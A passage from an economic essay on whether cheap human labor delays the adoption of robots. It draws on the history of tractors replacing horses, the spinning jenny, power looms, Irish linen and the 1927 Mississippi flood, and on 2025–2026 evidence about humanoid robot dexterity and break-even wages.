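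Tractors took decades to replace horses, partly because horses got cheaper. After inflation, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915. Tractors also raised farm output, which lowered the price of feed. As northern farms and cities gave up their horses, horse prices fell in the South too. They halved in the states from Kentucky to Mississippi between 1920 and 1925, when only 1.3% of farms there had a tractor. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped their trade-in horses to the South to reduce the supply in California. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that cheap horses undercut the tractor in the South just as models suited to cotton appeared. The argument about cheap human labor is very similar, with office workers in place of horses.

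Cheap farm labor also slowed the spread of tractors. Farming with horses took more labor than farming with tractors, and *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, finds that it became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose. Real farm wages halved in the early 1930s and then doubled in the 1940s, when tractors spread much faster.

In 1940 more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960 tractors supplied 97% of farm horsepower. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* (The Geography of Transport Systems), wrote that there was always a wage at which Britain's horses could have kept their jobs, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

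Horses lost their work even though their feed got cheaper. Hay halved in price between 1910 and 1930, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's own time probably did not get cheaper by as much, so the total cost of keeping a horse fell by less than the price of hay.

There are good reasons to think people will do better than horses did. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines beat horses by about the same margin at every task, while AI is much better at some human tasks than at others, which leaves people something to specialize in. People can also learn to use new tools, and they own the machines and decide how to spend the proceeds. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, adds that as goods got cheaper, Americans moved their spending toward services, where more of each dollar goes to workers. If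 AI took over 85% of spending and labor made up 30% of the cost of the rest, workers would still receive 4.5% of all spending.

These arguments are more reassuring for a nurse or a music teacher than for a warehouse picker, since few customers care whether a person packed their order. Tabarrok also describes a bad case in which fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence replace many workers without making the economy much richer.

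People are worse off than horses in one respect, because their labor could stay cheap for longer. When horse prices fell, breeders raised fewer foals. By 1931 they were raising only about half as many as they needed to replace the existing stock, so the surplus shrank as old horses died. By contrast, someone who loses an office job at 35 may be looking for physical work for the next 30 years.

### What could raise or lower the floor

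Suppose a person needs $15,000 a year to live on and works 2,000 hours. Without other income, the lowest pay that person can accept is $7.50 an hour.

Automation could lower this floor by making food and housing cheaper. RethinkX's *Why will all products and services get cheaper not just some* argues that robots will bring down the price of services such as health care and education as well as goods. But living costs may fall more slowly than robot costs, and housing is one reason. According to Vernon, in *Rapid Construction Techniques*, construction makes up about 60% of the cost of a new home and labor about half of that, so cutting labor costs by 80% would make the home only about 25% cheaper, and land might become more expensive. If the person in the example spends $6,000 on rent and $4,000 on food, and rent falls by a quarter and food by half, the floor drops from $7.50 to $5.75 an hour,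 which is still five times the break-even wage of Binder's ideal robot.

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, could remove the wage floor. Restrepo mentions it as one way to share out income that would otherwise go mostly to the owners of compute. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* suggests that full automation would also weaken the common objection that taxing productive people to fund redistribution discourages them from working. With a basic income of $12,000 a year, the person in the example could get by on $1.50 an hour, and with $15,000 they would not need to earn anything. Pay could then fall close to the cost of even a very cheap robot.

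But people with a basic income could also refuse bad jobs. Many would probably turn down night-shift cleaning or roofing in August unless it paid well, while some would coach football or look after a public garden for almost nothing. Employers would then buy robots sooner for unpleasant jobs and later, if at all, for pleasant ones. A top-up paid only to people with jobs would instead encourage them to stay in low-paid work, so it would probably slow automation across more kinds of jobs. Even people who worked for nothing would need supervision, insurance and safety equipment, which could easily cost an employer more than the 25 cents an hour that RethinkX expects robot work to cost.

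A minimum wage makes robots more competitive by keeping pay from falling as robots get cheaper. At a legal minimum of $15 an hour, Binder's robot pays for itself in 12 weeks, or within about a year if any one of the assumptions in the table fails. This fits the evidence that American manufacturers adopted more robots when minimum wages rose. People who could not find work at $15 might still work for themselves or off the books, where the law has less effect. In countries with a high minimum wage, competition among these workers would then lower earnings in odd jobs and home repairs more than in factories.

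### Early robots and the price of labor

The first robots to do useful work will cost employers far more than $30,000. RethinkX concedes that high-end industrial models still cost hundreds of thousands of dollars before integration, downtime and upkeep, but argues that costs fall with volume, as they did for solar panels. One leading manufacturer's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to about $25,000 in 2025, although some of that drop may come from selling smaller, simpler models.

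Costs will fall this way only if enough employers buy robots while they are still expensive. A $100,000 robot that works non-stop for three years at a quarter of human pace has a break-even wage of about $15 an hour, even if control and upkeep cost nothing. Employers who pay $30 an hour would buy it, but those who pay $10 would not. At a price of $30,000, the break-even wage is under $5, and the robot is cheaper for both.

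If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of output, as Todd assumes, cutting the cost of a robot from $100,000 to $30,000 takes roughly a fortyfold increase in production, from Todd's starting figure of 10,000 robots a year to about 400,000. If pay drops to $10 an hour before then, robot makers will have to rely on employers whose labor is still expensive because of a minimum wage, a shortage of skilled workers or the danger of the job. A few large industries with such employers might buy enough robots.

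## The view that ability, not price, holds robots back

Both views so far assume that a robot can do the job and focus on its cost. For most physical work in 2026, no such robot exists. An employer cannot buy a machine that rewires an old house or washes a frail patient, so the pay of electricians and care workers does not explain why people still do this work. Pay starts to matter only when a robot can nearly do the job well enough.

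### When no wage is high enough

As a robot's pace relative to a person's nears zero, the break-even wage rises without limit. The hypothetical $60,000-a-year machine breaks even at a wage of $30 an hour if it works at half a person's pace, $150 at a tenth, and $1,500 at a hundredth.

A robot can make so many mistakes that it isn't worth using even if it is free. Suppose a task takes a person 10 minutes, and each time the robot fails, someone spends 11 minutes clearing up and 10 more doing the task. If the robot succeeds 52% of the time, 100 attempts leave 48 failures and 1,008 minutes of human work, compared with 1,000 minutes to do all 100 tasks by hand. The employer is better off without the robot at any wage, because a higher wage raises the cost of both options in the same proportion.

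At 95% success, the robot leaves 105 minutes of human work and saves about 15 hours. If it costs $250 to run for those 100 tasks, it pays for itself when workers cost more than about $17 an hour. Cheap labor could keep this robot out of a workplace, but it doesn't affect whether a workplace would use the robot that succeeds 52% of the time.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks humanoid robots are far from good enough. Their makers hope to train neural networks on large amounts of data, as was done for speech recognition, image labeling and chatbots. Tesla and the start-up Figure, for example, planned to train their robots on video of people using their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that the earlier systems did not learn from raw data alone. Speech systems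 first split sound into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers had developed by studying what listeners need to hear. Image systems look for the same small patterns all over a picture, an idea that came from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Engineers had long experience of recording and sending sound, pictures and text, but nobody has comparable experience with touch.

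Human hands rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a person takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs the fingertips, the same person fumbles several attempts and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that video leaves out too much for a robot to learn dexterity from it, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but the evidence on touch comes from other people's laboratories.

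Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but thinks this matters little for industrial production. People farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers that the wearer opens and closes with a cable. Engineers can mount a welding torch on a robot's arm so that it doesn't need to grip one. They can also redesign the work, for instance by using connectors that line themselves up, or equipment built in modules so that a robot can replace a faulty module.

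The match video supports both Brooks and Binder. The person with numb fingertips lit the match, but took four times as long as usual, and a robot slowed that much breaks even only if human wages are four times as high. Poor touch can therefore make a robot more expensive without making it useless. The comparison with prostheses is less convincing, since someone using a hook still has a human brain and can feel the cable pull at the shoulder. Binder assumes a capable brain because the argument is about what robots could do once AGI controls them. Brooks is writing about the robots and training methods of 2025, and expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids but that don't look human.

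### Holson's household tasks

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, published fifteen household tasks for robots, with bronze, silver and gold medals in five categories. They included unlocking a door with a key, turning a sock inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Holson believed that robots trained on human demonstrations could do well only at tasks that needed little precision and no sense of force or touch, so he picked tasks that seemed to need more. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest ones.

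Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, using cameras alone. A camera near the fingers shows how the rubber tips and the object deform, and the model can infer force from that. Holson told Scientific American that he had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. These results are good evidence against the strongest form of Brooks's claim. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most of the tasks took less than nine hours of new training data. A comparison model without the company's earlier robot training failed at all of them, so the earlier training clearly helped.

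The robots were still far from worth employing. They succeeded 52% of the time on average, the same rate as the robot in the example that was not worth using even if it were free. Holson's rules also let a robot take up to ten times as long as a person. A robot that took that long and failed half the time would have a relative throughput of about a twentieth. At that throughput, the hypothetical machine's break-even wage would be $300 an hour, excluding the cost of clearing up after its failures.

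Two of the gold-medal tasks were physically impossible for the robot because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and the rules forbid the tool it needed to peel an orange. Both tasks were still unclaimed when Holson published a harder list in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, as were one of the door tasks and a one-handed version of the key task. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* credits a Chinese firm with peeling oranges, unlocking doors and flipping socks, up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence and with 30% fewer training samples.

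To complete the harder list, robots must catch a thrown egg, hammer a nail flush with the wood, put on a duvet cover, sort a poker hand and help a person carry a coffee table through a door. In 2026, Binder wrote that the list was still undone. Holson says today's robots have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

Such demonstrations are weak evidence of how a robot would do in an ordinary kitchen. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene someone arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. Physical Intelligence's results are more informative than most because the company published its success rates. But Holson says the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step toward handling such changes seems to take about ten times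 as much data. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review similarly concluded in October that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have practiced but will very probably fail at anything else. There are some signs of progress, such as a newer Physical Intelligence model that nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says they are at least six years away. He points out that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the road in 2009, but he could not buy a ride in one until 2024.

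### What humanoids can do in late 2026

Robots have improved much faster at moving around than at using their hands. In August 2026 a Chinese humanoid ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, faster than any person has, then crashed into the barrier because it could not stop. Candelon and Asséo, who visited robot companies in Shenzhen and Beijing, say in *The jagged frontier gets a body* (2026) that robots already clean and inspect at scale. They expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15. Asséo helps sell Chinese robots in Europe, so these estimates may be optimistic.

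The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that humanoids may enter homes first instead. Slowness matters less there, because a robot can spend all afternoon on the laundry without earning an hourly wage. However, according to a summary in Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), the magazine also found that about 60% of humanoids collect data, serve researchers or entertain people, and that everyday work would need more durable parts. Reflex Robotics is trying to build joints that last for 20 million bends. A joint that bent every five seconds around the clock would reach that number in a little over three years.

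Robots that dance or collect data do not compete with workers on price, so falling wages would not affect their sales. The humanoids closest to doing ordinary jobs mostly move parts. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure robot moves components from containers to trolleys. According to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, a BMW manager said the robots were still slower than people but improving quickly. General Motors is trying out robots with arms and hands but no legs. Ben Armstrong, who runs a research center on industry at MIT, said that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs.

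Reuters found much less capable robots at a training center in Liuzhou, in southern China, where people in headsets guide humanoids through sorting crates, packaging noodles and making coffee. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports that an experienced trainer might get one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. The center sells the data to train other robots, and its staff see no clear way for it to make a profit. The head of one Chinese robotics firm called much of what the public sees "dancing disguised as working".

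Price is already an obstacle for robots that are able to do a job. Agility Robotics, a humanoid maker, has shortened its robots' charging times, but Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, calls their relatively high cost a hurdle to widespread adoption. A company that uses Physical Intelligence's models reported in February that each new version made its robots faster and more reliable, though it still kept people ready to step in remotely. Cheap labor could already delay sales of robots for packing orders and moving parts, but it makes no difference yet in cooking, nursing or plumbing, where robots still lack the ability.

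How much low pay delays robots depends partly on how long robots remain nearly good enough. If they went from failing half the time to being faster and cheaper than people within two years, low wages would cause little delay. If reliability improves slowly, as it did for self-driving cars, employers could spend a decade choosing between a mediocre robot and a low-paid worker.

### How much industrial work needs hands

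Binder asks how much physical ability an economy needs in order to build more of itself. He starts with data on what each American industry buys from the others, replaces human labor with chips and robots in the calculation, and works out which industries would grow if the aim were to make more chips and robots. Construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industries dominate the result, while consumer goods and most services nearly disappear.

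Binder then uses O*NET, a US government database of what each job involves, to list the tasks in the remaining occupations, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

| Kind of task | Share of labor | How a machine could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, coordination and other tasks that need no body | More than half | AI does them remotely, or nobody needs to do them |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI at the controls |
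| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone that carries them |
| Hands-on work | 33% | Robot bodies |

Factory jobs account for half of the hands-on work, field work such as construction for 32%, and maintenance and repair for 18%, or about 6% of all labor. Factories are the easiest places to automate because engineers control the surroundings. Repair is the hardest work to automate because breakdowns are irregular and often happen in cramped places. Binder guesses that an AGI with today's machines could do all but a few percent of tasks. The exceptions would mostly be work done by feel, out of sight, and work with floppy materials.

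The breakdown shows that hands matter less to industry than the word "physical" suggests, but it counts the tasks on a job's list, so a task that takes five minutes a day may count as much as one that takes six hours. Binder sorted the tasks by judgment and did not check each construction task against an existing machine. The estimate also assumes AGI, so it does not show what a robot could do today.

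It also leaves out most of the jobs that displaced office workers would look for, such as waiting tables, babysitting and care work, because a robot-building economy doesn't need them. A low-paid cleaner could therefore keep working for years after robots had taken over the steel mills. Within industry, Binder expects displaced workers to be available almost for free to do the tasks that robots cannot, with AI instructing them. If so, cheap labor would help the expansion.

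### Wire harnesses as a test case

A wire harness is the bundle of cables that carries power and signals around a car. Workers lay the wires along set routes on a board, fix them in place and tape them together. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape wires, but no machine routes a whole harness. Laboratory robots are only starting to push single wires into clamps. Much of the work is done in countries with low factory pay, such as Mexico, Morocco and Tunisia.

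Robots' limited ability explains this well. A cable has no fixed shape and moves in ways that are hard to predict. Harnesses also vary so much from car to car that a machine that repeats one motion is of little use.

Price explains it too, and Binder notes that cheap labor has beaten fixed automation here. Even at full human pace, the hypothetical machine breaks even only at a wage of $15 an hour, so it would lose to a worker who costs $5. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because cheap labor may be the reason nobody has developed a better machine. That would be a case of induced innovation, and it would look the same as a lack of ability.

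Looking at the same work where pay is high can help separate the effects of ability and price. Well-paid technicians in the United States and Europe also build aircraft wiring harnesses largely by hand, which suggests that ability is the main obstacle. But aircraft makers need few copies of each harness, so even a capable machine might not earn back its cost.

Comparing whole countries is less useful. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to Candelon and Asséo, although its factory workers earn much less than American ones. This could mean that low pay does little to slow automation, or only that China has many factories.

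Changes over time would be better evidence. If harness workers' pay doubled and plants soon bought routing machines, price had been the obstacle. If plants in Morocco automated as soon as robots could handle cable, with no change in pay, ability had been the obstacle. A wage rise that only moved the work to another low-paid country would not show which it was.

The most direct evidence would be a trial of a few months on a real production line, with published figures for the robot's speed, its failures and the minutes people spent fixing them. Those figures would give a break-even wage, above which the robot is cheaper than a worker. If that wage were $200 an hour, pay differences between the countries that make harnesses would be irrelevant, because workers would be cheaper than the robot in all of them. If it were $12, a German plant would buy the robot and a Moroccan one would not.

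## Whether low wages delayed textile machines

Eighteenth-century textile machines are a better test than wire harnesses of whether cheap labor delays automation, because the textile machines clearly worked. With wire harnesses, it is hard to tell whether robots cost too much or can't do the work. British households bought spinning jennies by the thousand, while French households bought almost none, though they could have had the same machine. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the jenny was profitable only where labor was expensive compared with machines. Other historians dispute the wage figures behind this argument.

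### What a jenny was worth to a spinner

A woman at a spinning wheel spun one thread at a time. In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the spinning jenny, which turned a row of spindles from a single wheel. The first jennies had 12 spindles, and 24 soon became standard for home use. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, puts the price of a 24-spindle jenny at about 70 shillings, when a spinning wheel cost a shilling or less.

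Allen treats the purchase as an investment by a woman who spins at home, and asks what yearly return (r) it earned over the machine's ten-year life:

**Price of jenny = sum over years 1 to 10 of (value of labor saved − upkeep) ÷ (1 + r)^year**

The labor a spinner saves each year is the number of full days she used to spend spinning, multiplied by (1 − 1 ÷ output gain). The output gain is the amount of yarn she spins per hour with the jenny divided by the amount she spins per hour with the wheel.

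| Input | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Pay for a full day's spinning | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Days worked per year | 250 | 250 |
| Share of each day spent spinning | 40% | 40% |
| Output gain | 3 | 3 |
| Yearly upkeep | 10% of the price | 10% of the price |

Some of these inputs are guesses. Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies and halved them, and he took the upkeep figure from hand-spinning machines in 1950s India. The wage figures come from Arthur Young, an English writer on farming who toured both countries.

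In England, the spinner works the equivalent of 100 full days a year. The jenny saves two-thirds of them, worth about 417 pence. After 84 pence for upkeep, she gains 333 pence a year on an outlay of 840, a return of 38%. In France, the days saved are worth 600 sous and upkeep takes 280, leaving 320 sous a year on an outlay of 2,800, a return of only 2.5%. Allen had no jenny prices for India, so he estimated them from the general cost of capital goods and got a return of −5.2%. Other investments at the time paid about 15%, so by this reckoning a jenny was a very good investment in England and a bad one in France and India.

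When Allen varied the output gain and the hours, the return on a jenny ranged from 12% to 59% in England. It reached 15% in France in only one case and never rose above 7.3% in India. The number of jennies in use fits these results. Britain reportedly had 20,070 in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-supported factories. Few French cottagers had bought one, although the government had encouraged its use since 1771, when an inspector sent his son to Lancashire to get a jenny and had it copied.

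The price of the jenny kept it out of French cottages at least as much as cheap labor did. At Allen's exchange rate of two sous to the penny, French spinners earned 28% less than English ones, but a French jenny also cost two-thirds more. If French spinners could have bought jennies at the English price, the same formula gives a return of about 22%, even on French pay. With English pay and the French price, the return is just under 15%.

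Allen also uses the formula to explain why an Englishman invented the jenny. It probably cost no more than £500 to develop, but nobody in France or India had a reason to spend even that on a machine that would lose money there. This is a case of induced innovation. In *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, Allen (2013) applies the same idea to earlier English history and calculates that, at the wages of the time, a jenny would have returned less than 3% before 1700, 20% in 1700 and about 33% by the mid-1700s. He attributes the rise to the growing wool industry, which needed more spinners and had to pay them better.

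### Whether English spinners were well paid

Hand spinners left few records, because most were women and children who worked at home and were paid by the pound of yarn. For *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider collected more than 2,500 observations of pay from the account books of cloth merchants, parishes, workhouses and spinning schools. Most spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day. The average was 3.7 pence in the 1750s and 3.2 pence in the 1760s, compared with 8 pence in 1750 and 12 pence in the early 1770s in Allen's series.

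They also found that spinners typically produced about 2.5 pounds of yarn a week, much less than the pound a day that many writers had assumed. Widow Watson, who spun for the Essex merchant Thomas Griggs, brought in 63 pounds over 32 weeks, or about 2 pounds a week.

Humphries and Schneider suggest reasons why growing demand for yarn did not raise pay. Merchants who ran short of spinners could look further into the countryside, where women and children had little other paid work. Griggs, for example, employed about 400 people in 22 parishes. Yarn makers in Suffolk met once a year to agree what they would pay. Workhouses and prisons also supplied yarn. This ready supply of labor resembles the crowding that the first view expects among displaced office workers.

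Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that most of these women worked part time. The 8 pence was for a full day. The typical spinner in Allen's model worked 40% of full time and earned 3.2 pence, very close to the new figures. Allen added that spinning schools and charities employed beginners and people who could not support themselves, so their records understate what an ordinary spinner could do. For cotton, an 1823 history by Richard Guest and an 1899 American government survey both implied that a pound took a little over a day to spin.

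In their rejoinder, *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider pointed out that Guest's own example has three adults supplying one weaver with 12 pounds of yarn in 14 days. If they spent half their time spinning, each made about 0.57 pounds per full day of spinning. Humphries and Schneider noted that the 12-pence figure had disappeared from Allen's series. They also argued that hours mattered little to a merchant who paid by the pound. Such a merchant would want a machine when the price of spinning a pound rose, and their 2,187 observations of that price show no boom around 1760.

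The argument over hours also matters less for Allen's formula than it seems to, because the labor a jenny saves in that formula depends only on a spinner's yearly earnings. A woman who earned 3.2 pence a day for 250 days a year would have made a return of more than 50% on a jenny if it tripled her output and merchants kept paying the same rate per pound. If she found work on only half of those days, she would still have made about 17%. So jennies were worth buying in England even at the pay that Humphries and Schneider found.

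### Which parts of Allen's thesis survive

The claim that jennies were profitable in England still holds, but the explanation of their timing fails, at least for spinning in general, because the account books don't show the pay rise that was supposed to prompt the invention. The explanation could still be right for Lancashire, where Hargreaves worked. The blogger pseudoerasmus, in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, notes that Humphries and Schneider had few records for cotton or for that county. If workers rarely moved between regions, cotton spinners there could have been scarce and better paid while wool spinners elsewhere were not. Ten records from the north-west in the 1770s average nearly 6 pence a day, against about 4.5 pence nationally, but they are too few to settle the matter and date from after the invention.

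The comparison with France is uncertain. Allen's figure for French pay comes from Young, one of the observers Humphries and Schneider distrust, and they call for the same archival work on French spinners. If French spinners earned about 40% more in a year than Allen assumed, the jenny would have returned 15% there too. In 2011 the economists Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese also objected that a woman with a jenny would probably have spun more yarn instead of working fewer hours, which would have made the jenny profitable in both countries. Allen recalculated on that assumption, included related jobs such as carding (combing the fibers before spinning), and again found the jenny profitable only in England.

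English labor may also have cost no more per unit of output than French labor, if English workers earned more because they produced more. As an example of machines spreading without high wages, pseudoerasmus also notes that Italians were twisting silk thread by machine before 1700.

### Cheap workers as a reason to buy machines

Humphries and Schneider think the motive for the jenny may have been almost the reverse of the one Allen proposes. Plenty of women and children would work for low pay, but they were slow and their yarn was uneven. A machine that fixed both problems would let an employer make better use of them. In the 1970s, museum staff who tried out early jennies found them very uncomfortable for adults, who had to bend over to reach the wheel. A writer in the jenny's day noted that children of nine to twelve handled them easily. In that case, the jenny was partly a way to get an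 adult's output from a child.

Allen objects that the spinning jenny replaced women at spinning wheels with women at jennies, so low pay for women reduced the savings from the machine and was a reason not to buy it. Allen agrees with the rival view about the power loom, though, because mill owners used it to replace men with lower-paid women.

Both effects are consistent with the break-even wage if the people a machine replaces are different from the people who run it, because low pay for its operators lowers its yearly cost. Low pay for remote operators would likewise lower the yearly cost of a robot that needs a person to guide it.

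### High pay and the first power looms

By the 1780s machines were producing huge amounts of cheap yarn, which weavers had to turn into cloth. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016), weavers earned about as much as building laborers around 1770. From the late 1790s they earned more than building laborers for about 20 years, and at the peak two or three times as much. Close to a quarter of a million people worked as hand-loom weavers between 1810 and 1820.

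Inventors had been trying to replace hand weavers since the 1780s. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, spent about £30,000 on power looms without building one that made money. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first successful design in 1803. Counting stoppages, his loom passed the thread across the cloth 35 times a minute, a little over half the 65 that a good hand weaver managed.

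Horrocks's loom made up for this because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day in a factory and women operated it for less than hand weavers earned. A new machine also coated the yarn with flour paste before weaving, which saved so much time that one weaver and an assistant could mind two looms.

Allen calculates how fast a loom had to run to return 15% on the cost of a mill. At the pay weavers received between 1800 and 1814, it needed 38 passes a minute, very close to what Horrocks achieved. If weavers had earned only as much as building laborers, cloth would have been cheaper, and the loom would have needed about 64. Allen estimates that looms did not reach that speed until 1822, so ordinary pay would have delayed the power loom by nearly 20 years. The delay would probably have been longer, since firms already using looms made many of the improvements. Allen thinks that without the weavers' high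 pay, perhaps nobody would have invented a workable loom.

Allen's figures also allow a rough estimate of the effect of even lower pay. A 29-yard piece of cloth sold for 279 pence. Yarn and other costs that rose with output took about 205 pence, leaving 74 for the looms, the building and the fixed wages. If weavers had earned laborers' pay, the cloth would have sold for 249 pence and left only 44, so looms would have had to run 1.7 times as fast to cover those fixed costs.

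If weavers had earned about 5 shillings a week less than laborers, the price would have been about 219 pence, leaving 14 pence. A loom would then have had to make about 200 passes a minute, a speed looms did not reach until about 1860. This estimate is only approximate because it keeps other prices at their 1800–14 levels. It fits Allen's view of Ireland, where pay was so low before the 1850s that an inventor would have needed a late-nineteenth-century loom.

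### How falling pay kept hand weaving alive

The high pay did not last. Weavers of one kind of cotton cloth, which power looms did not yet make, earned less in each successive period. All the loom counts except the last come from an 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook, an online collection of historical documents. The last is a contemporary estimate.

| Period | Weekly pay for the cloth | Power looms in use |
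|---|---|---|
| 1804–11 | 20 shillings | Few |
| 1811–18 | 14 shillings 7 pence | About 2,000 around Manchester in 1818 |
| 1818–25 | 8 shillings 9 pence | 5,732 around Manchester in 1821, at least 10,000 in Britain by 1823 |
| 1825–32 | 6 shillings 4 pence | About 100,000 in Britain by 1833 |

Weavers' pay was falling well before there were enough power looms to explain it. About 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, and according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, machinery could not have caused their distress because the power loom was still at an early stage. Weavers in the west of Scotland also competed with Irish immigrants. An excess of workers alone could apparently push pay down a long way in a trade that was easy to enter, and the argument about displaced office workers depends on this effect.

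Power looms then made cloth even cheaper. A hand weaver earned what was left of the cloth's price after yarn and other costs, so weavers' incomes fell with the price. Allen found that by 1840 laborers in Lancashire earned three times as much as hand-loom weavers, whose pay had fallen to bare subsistence.

Many weavers kept working by hand anyway. If each of the 100,000 power looms of 1833 ran for 12 hours a day, six days a week, they could have woven as much as roughly 180,000 to 230,000 good hand weavers, nearly as many as had worked in the trade at its peak. Yet in an official 1840 report quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, a Mr. Hickson was surprised at how many hand looms were still in use. According to Allen, the power loom drove Britain's cotton hand weavers out of business by the 1840s. Since power looms could undercut a hand weaver earning a laborer's wage from about 1822, low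 pay kept hand weaving going for about 20 extra years.

Hand weavers' low pay did little to slow the power loom. The number of power looms in Britain rose about tenfold in the ten years after 1823, while hand weavers' pay was near its lowest. By then mill owners had a much better loom than Horrocks's, and they kept improving it, to about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 130 in 1842. High pay had earlier made a slow, unreliable machine worth buying, and low pay came after the machine was established. If office workers crowd into physical jobs before robots are much good, low pay will come first. That is closer to the case where a loom would have needed the speed of 1860 to be worth buying.

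### Irish linen

Irish linen weaving shows how low pay could delay the use of machines when pay was already low before they arrived. Cotton power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, and from 1825 machines could also spin the flax. But in the 1840s linen weavers in Ulster, in the north of Ireland, still worked by hand for about a shilling a day, even though power looms were available across the Irish Sea. Pay rose after the famine of the 1840s killed many people and drove others abroad, and manufacturers began installing power looms in the 1850s, a delay of about 25 years. Allen points out that Ulster was so closely tied to Britain that differences in law, culture or knowledge cannot easily explain the delay.

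When Ulster's manufacturers finally switched to power looms, they could use machines that English firms had spent decades improving. France also skipped the early power looms and adopted a later, faster design. Low wages in one place can therefore delay a machine's adoption there until employers elsewhere have paid to improve it, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly they do so.

### Machines that did one job

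The jenny could only spin and the power loom could only weave, so there were still trades that no machine could do when the loom displaced weavers. People who got into those trades did well. The real pay of building laborers in Lancashire, for example, doubled between 1770 and 1850. Robots that could learn many jobs might also take over the trades that displaced workers move into, so pay would have less chance to recover.

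The same generality could also shorten the delay. Horrocks could sell his loom only to people who wove cloth, so whether it was worth developing depended on weavers' pay. A maker of general-purpose robots could start with employers whose labor is still expensive. Low pay for cleaners would then delay the use of robots in cleaning but not their development. That advantage would shrink if displaced office workers pushed down pay in most physical trades at once.

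## What employers did when labor became scarcer or cheaper

English and French spinners differed in much more than pay, so historians can still argue about why the French did without the jenny. Economists have looked for cleaner comparisons, in which a flood, a treaty or a change in the law suddenly gave some employers more or fewer workers than similar employers had. If the two groups had been following similar trends before the event, the gap that opens afterwards is a fair estimate of the effect of the change in labor.

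Most of these events made labor scarcer, whereas office workers crowding into physical jobs would make it more plentiful. A surplus of labor may not simply reverse the effects of a shortage. Some employers give up machines when labor gets cheap, as when hand car washes displaced automatic ones in Britain, but most keep a machine they have already paid for.

### Cotton farms after the 1927 flood

In the early twentieth century, cotton planters along the lower Mississippi relied on poorly paid Black sharecroppers and laborers, whom they kept partly by force. State laws forbade planters to hire away each other's workers and made it a crime to be jobless and homeless. Replacing mules with tractors to prepare and cultivate cotton fields cut the labor needed by about 30%, but Southern planters hardly used tractors before the 1930s.

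The harvest was probably part of the reason. Planters still needed many people to pick cotton by hand, so they hired workers by the year. A worker already under contract for the harvest cost little extra at planting time, so a tractor that saved labor only in the spring saved the planter very little money.

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters controlled the refugee camps, where guards forced Black refugees to work and whipped some who tried to leave. Many families went to Chicago and other cities instead of returning to the plantations. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee by how much of each had flooded. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by about 14% in flooded counties relative to the others. White people moved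 in, so the total population hardly changed, but the newcomers probably cost more to hire.

The table shows how a fully flooded county differed from a similar county that stayed dry.

| Difference in the flooded county | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of farm machinery | None detectable | 46% higher | 124% higher |
| Tractors per farm | 0.01 more | 0.04 more | 0.62 more |
| Average farm size | None detectable | 20% larger | 106% larger |

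Planters were slow to buy machines after losing workers. They first replaced the mules and horses that had drowned, and the gap in machinery opened only during the 1930s. It kept widening as better machines, including the mechanical cotton picker, came onto the market.

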